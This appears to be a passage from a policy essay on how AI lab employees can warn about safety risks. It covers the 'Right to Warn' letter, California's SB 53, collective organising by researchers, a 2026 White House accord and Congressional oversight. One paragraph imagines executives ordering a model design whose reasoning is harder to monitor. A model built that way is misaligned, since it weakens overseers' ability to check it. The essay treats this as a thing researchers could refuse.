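OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to the anonymous hotline it had announced three months earlier. Its reply, as printed by Platformer, did not accept the letter's four principles. Platformer also criticised the signatories for giving so few details. In the accompanying New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied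 this. The details may have been missing because giving them would have meant breaking the contracts that, according to the letter, stopped people from speaking.

California lawmakers have since adopted parts of the first two principles in SB 53, which bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities and requires an anonymous reporting channel. The letter's contribution is hard to judge because Vox's report on OpenAI's exit agreements had already drawn attention to the problem. California has not adopted the fourth principle, which would help an employee most after her company had ignored everything else she tried.

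In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies signed the next letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about a hundred times as many as had signed *A Right to Warn*. *Pacing the Frontier* was about the speed of AI development, while the earlier letter had been about employees' freedom to speak.

Executives soon used the same language in public. Dario Amodei titled his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman agreed with it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay but did not join Anthropic and OpenAI in promising to admit outside evaluators.

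The signatories may have made it easier for executives to say this, but the July attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation also came before Amodei's essay, so nobody can separate the signatories' influence from the effects of those events. Signing a letter takes only a minute, so an executive cannot tell how many of the 1,300 signatories would give up anything if he ignored it.

Executives who agree to slow down also expose their companies to antitrust claims. Within a week of the essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Such a claim may fail, but it gives companies a reason to avoid a firm agreement with each other.

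### Organised researchers

Astral Codex Ten proposes that AI researchers organise themselves. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, supports interested employees and is looking for ways to do more. Organisers would not necessarily need a recognised union, because US labour law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over pay or working conditions. The post suggests that two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough.

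A company may not fire people for joining such a group, planning demands together or striking over working conditions, although it can hire permanent replacements for strikers. Several things safety staff want could count as working conditions, including protection for whistleblowers and the size of a safety team. The automation of AI research could count too, and because it threatens researchers' own jobs, it might interest colleagues who care little about safety.

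A dangerous launch is a weaker case because it might harm everyone, and lawyers generally treat a danger as a working condition only if it affects the workplace more than the rest of the world. If the tester and her colleagues went on strike only to postpone the launch, the company could probably fire them. A formally recognised union would not solve this because, although the company would have to bargain with it in good faith, the union would face tighter limits on campaigning about anything except the workplace.

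The proposal therefore relies mainly on the scarcity of top AI researchers. According to the post, each is worth tens of millions of dollars, and a company would be very reluctant to fire dozens of them even if the law allowed it.

An invented example shows why they might be stronger together. Suppose that launching on time is again worth 10 units to the company, and that 12 researchers run its largest training runs. If one leaves, the company loses 1 unit, because the others can cover her work. If all 12 leave in the same week, it loses 40, because nobody else can do the work. Suppose also that each is 30 per cent likely to resign over the launch. If they decide separately, three or four will probably leave, and the company will lose about 4 units, so the executive will still launch. The chance that all 12 will leave is about one in two million.

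If the researchers have agreed to leave together and the executive thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they will, his expected loss is 12 units, so he is better off waiting. Each researcher could also promise to leave only if at least nine others did, which would remove the fear of resigning alone. Kokotajlo's colleagues in 2024 had no such agreement and left one at a time over several months.

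The best evidence that a joint threat can work is the letter OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023. Nearly all of them threatened to leave, and the directors gave in within two days. But the staff were supporting the chief executive, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees who wanted to delay a launch would have neither advantage, and their colleagues might organise against them to protect the value of their own shares.

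Organised staff could also ask for commitments that companies find hard to make to each other. Suppose OpenAI's executives ordered a design that made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and said that Anthropic would build it first if OpenAI's researchers refused. Those researchers could ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would refuse too. If both groups agreed to refuse, each company would have less reason to fear that the other would build it first, though Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek still could. Antitrust law is more lenient towards agreements among workers than among companies, but according to the post, this example might be on the border of what is legal.

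A standing group could check whether executives kept their word. The post argues that this would also help honest executives, because outsiders would have more reason to believe them. Its suggested demands include a date by which evaluators must have employee-level access, and disclosure of how a company divides its computing power. Such disclosure would have helped Jan Leike, who had no agreed way to measure whether his team was getting its 20 per cent.

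There are several reasons to doubt that this would work. US labour law does not protect supervisors, so some of the senior researchers whose departure would hurt most might have no legal protection. Researchers on work visas could have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. A fired employee may wait years to win her case, and the disputed model would be obsolete by then. Organising also takes trust, and several former OpenAI employees say staff are now afraid to talk. The post does not describe any demand the coalition has won.

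Researchers may also become easier to replace. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems could begin to make them obsolete as soon as 2027, and urges them to organise quickly. If a company could replace 12 people with its own model, their threat to leave would lose most of its force just as the models became more dangerous.

### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of advanced models. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent external auditors, and have an independent board committee review the auditors' findings.

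The accord could give an overruled tester two more people to approach: an auditor who does not work for the chief executive, and a director whose job includes reading the auditor's report. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding".

| Obligation | Who can enforce it | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's ban on retaliation | The employee, through a lawsuit, or California's Labor Commissioner | Damages and court orders, or a fine of up to $10,000 |
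| SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework | California's Attorney General | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Fines, and restrictions on a model in the EU |
| Employees' right to act together over working conditions | The National Labor Relations Board | Reinstatement and back pay |
| The White House accord | Nobody directly | Criticism |

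SB 53 might unintentionally make part of the accord enforceable, because it bans large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. If a company falsely announced that independent auditors had checked its controls, an employee could report the statement to the Attorney General with full legal protection. California also passed laws in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, which should make it easier to tell whether an auditor is qualified.

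Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida wins, a judge would have more power over OpenAI's work than any of its safety staff have. But a lawsuit moves too slowly to help with a launch two weeks away.

Members of Congress have mostly asked for information. After OpenAI fired the three researchers, Representative Greg Casar asked what the company was hiding and promised to send it a demand for transparency (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's pause in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

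Casar's party was then in the minority and could not compel Altman to do anything. That changes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Their planned investigations include one into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committees will be able to demand documents and require executives to testify under oath, and one of their first requests could be for written objections that executives ignored.

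Casar has also said that the public deserves to hear from worried employees directly. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", but LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Until the federal bill passes, an employee would be safer taking her warning to California's Attorney General than to Congress, though the Attorney General has less power to question her chief executive in public.
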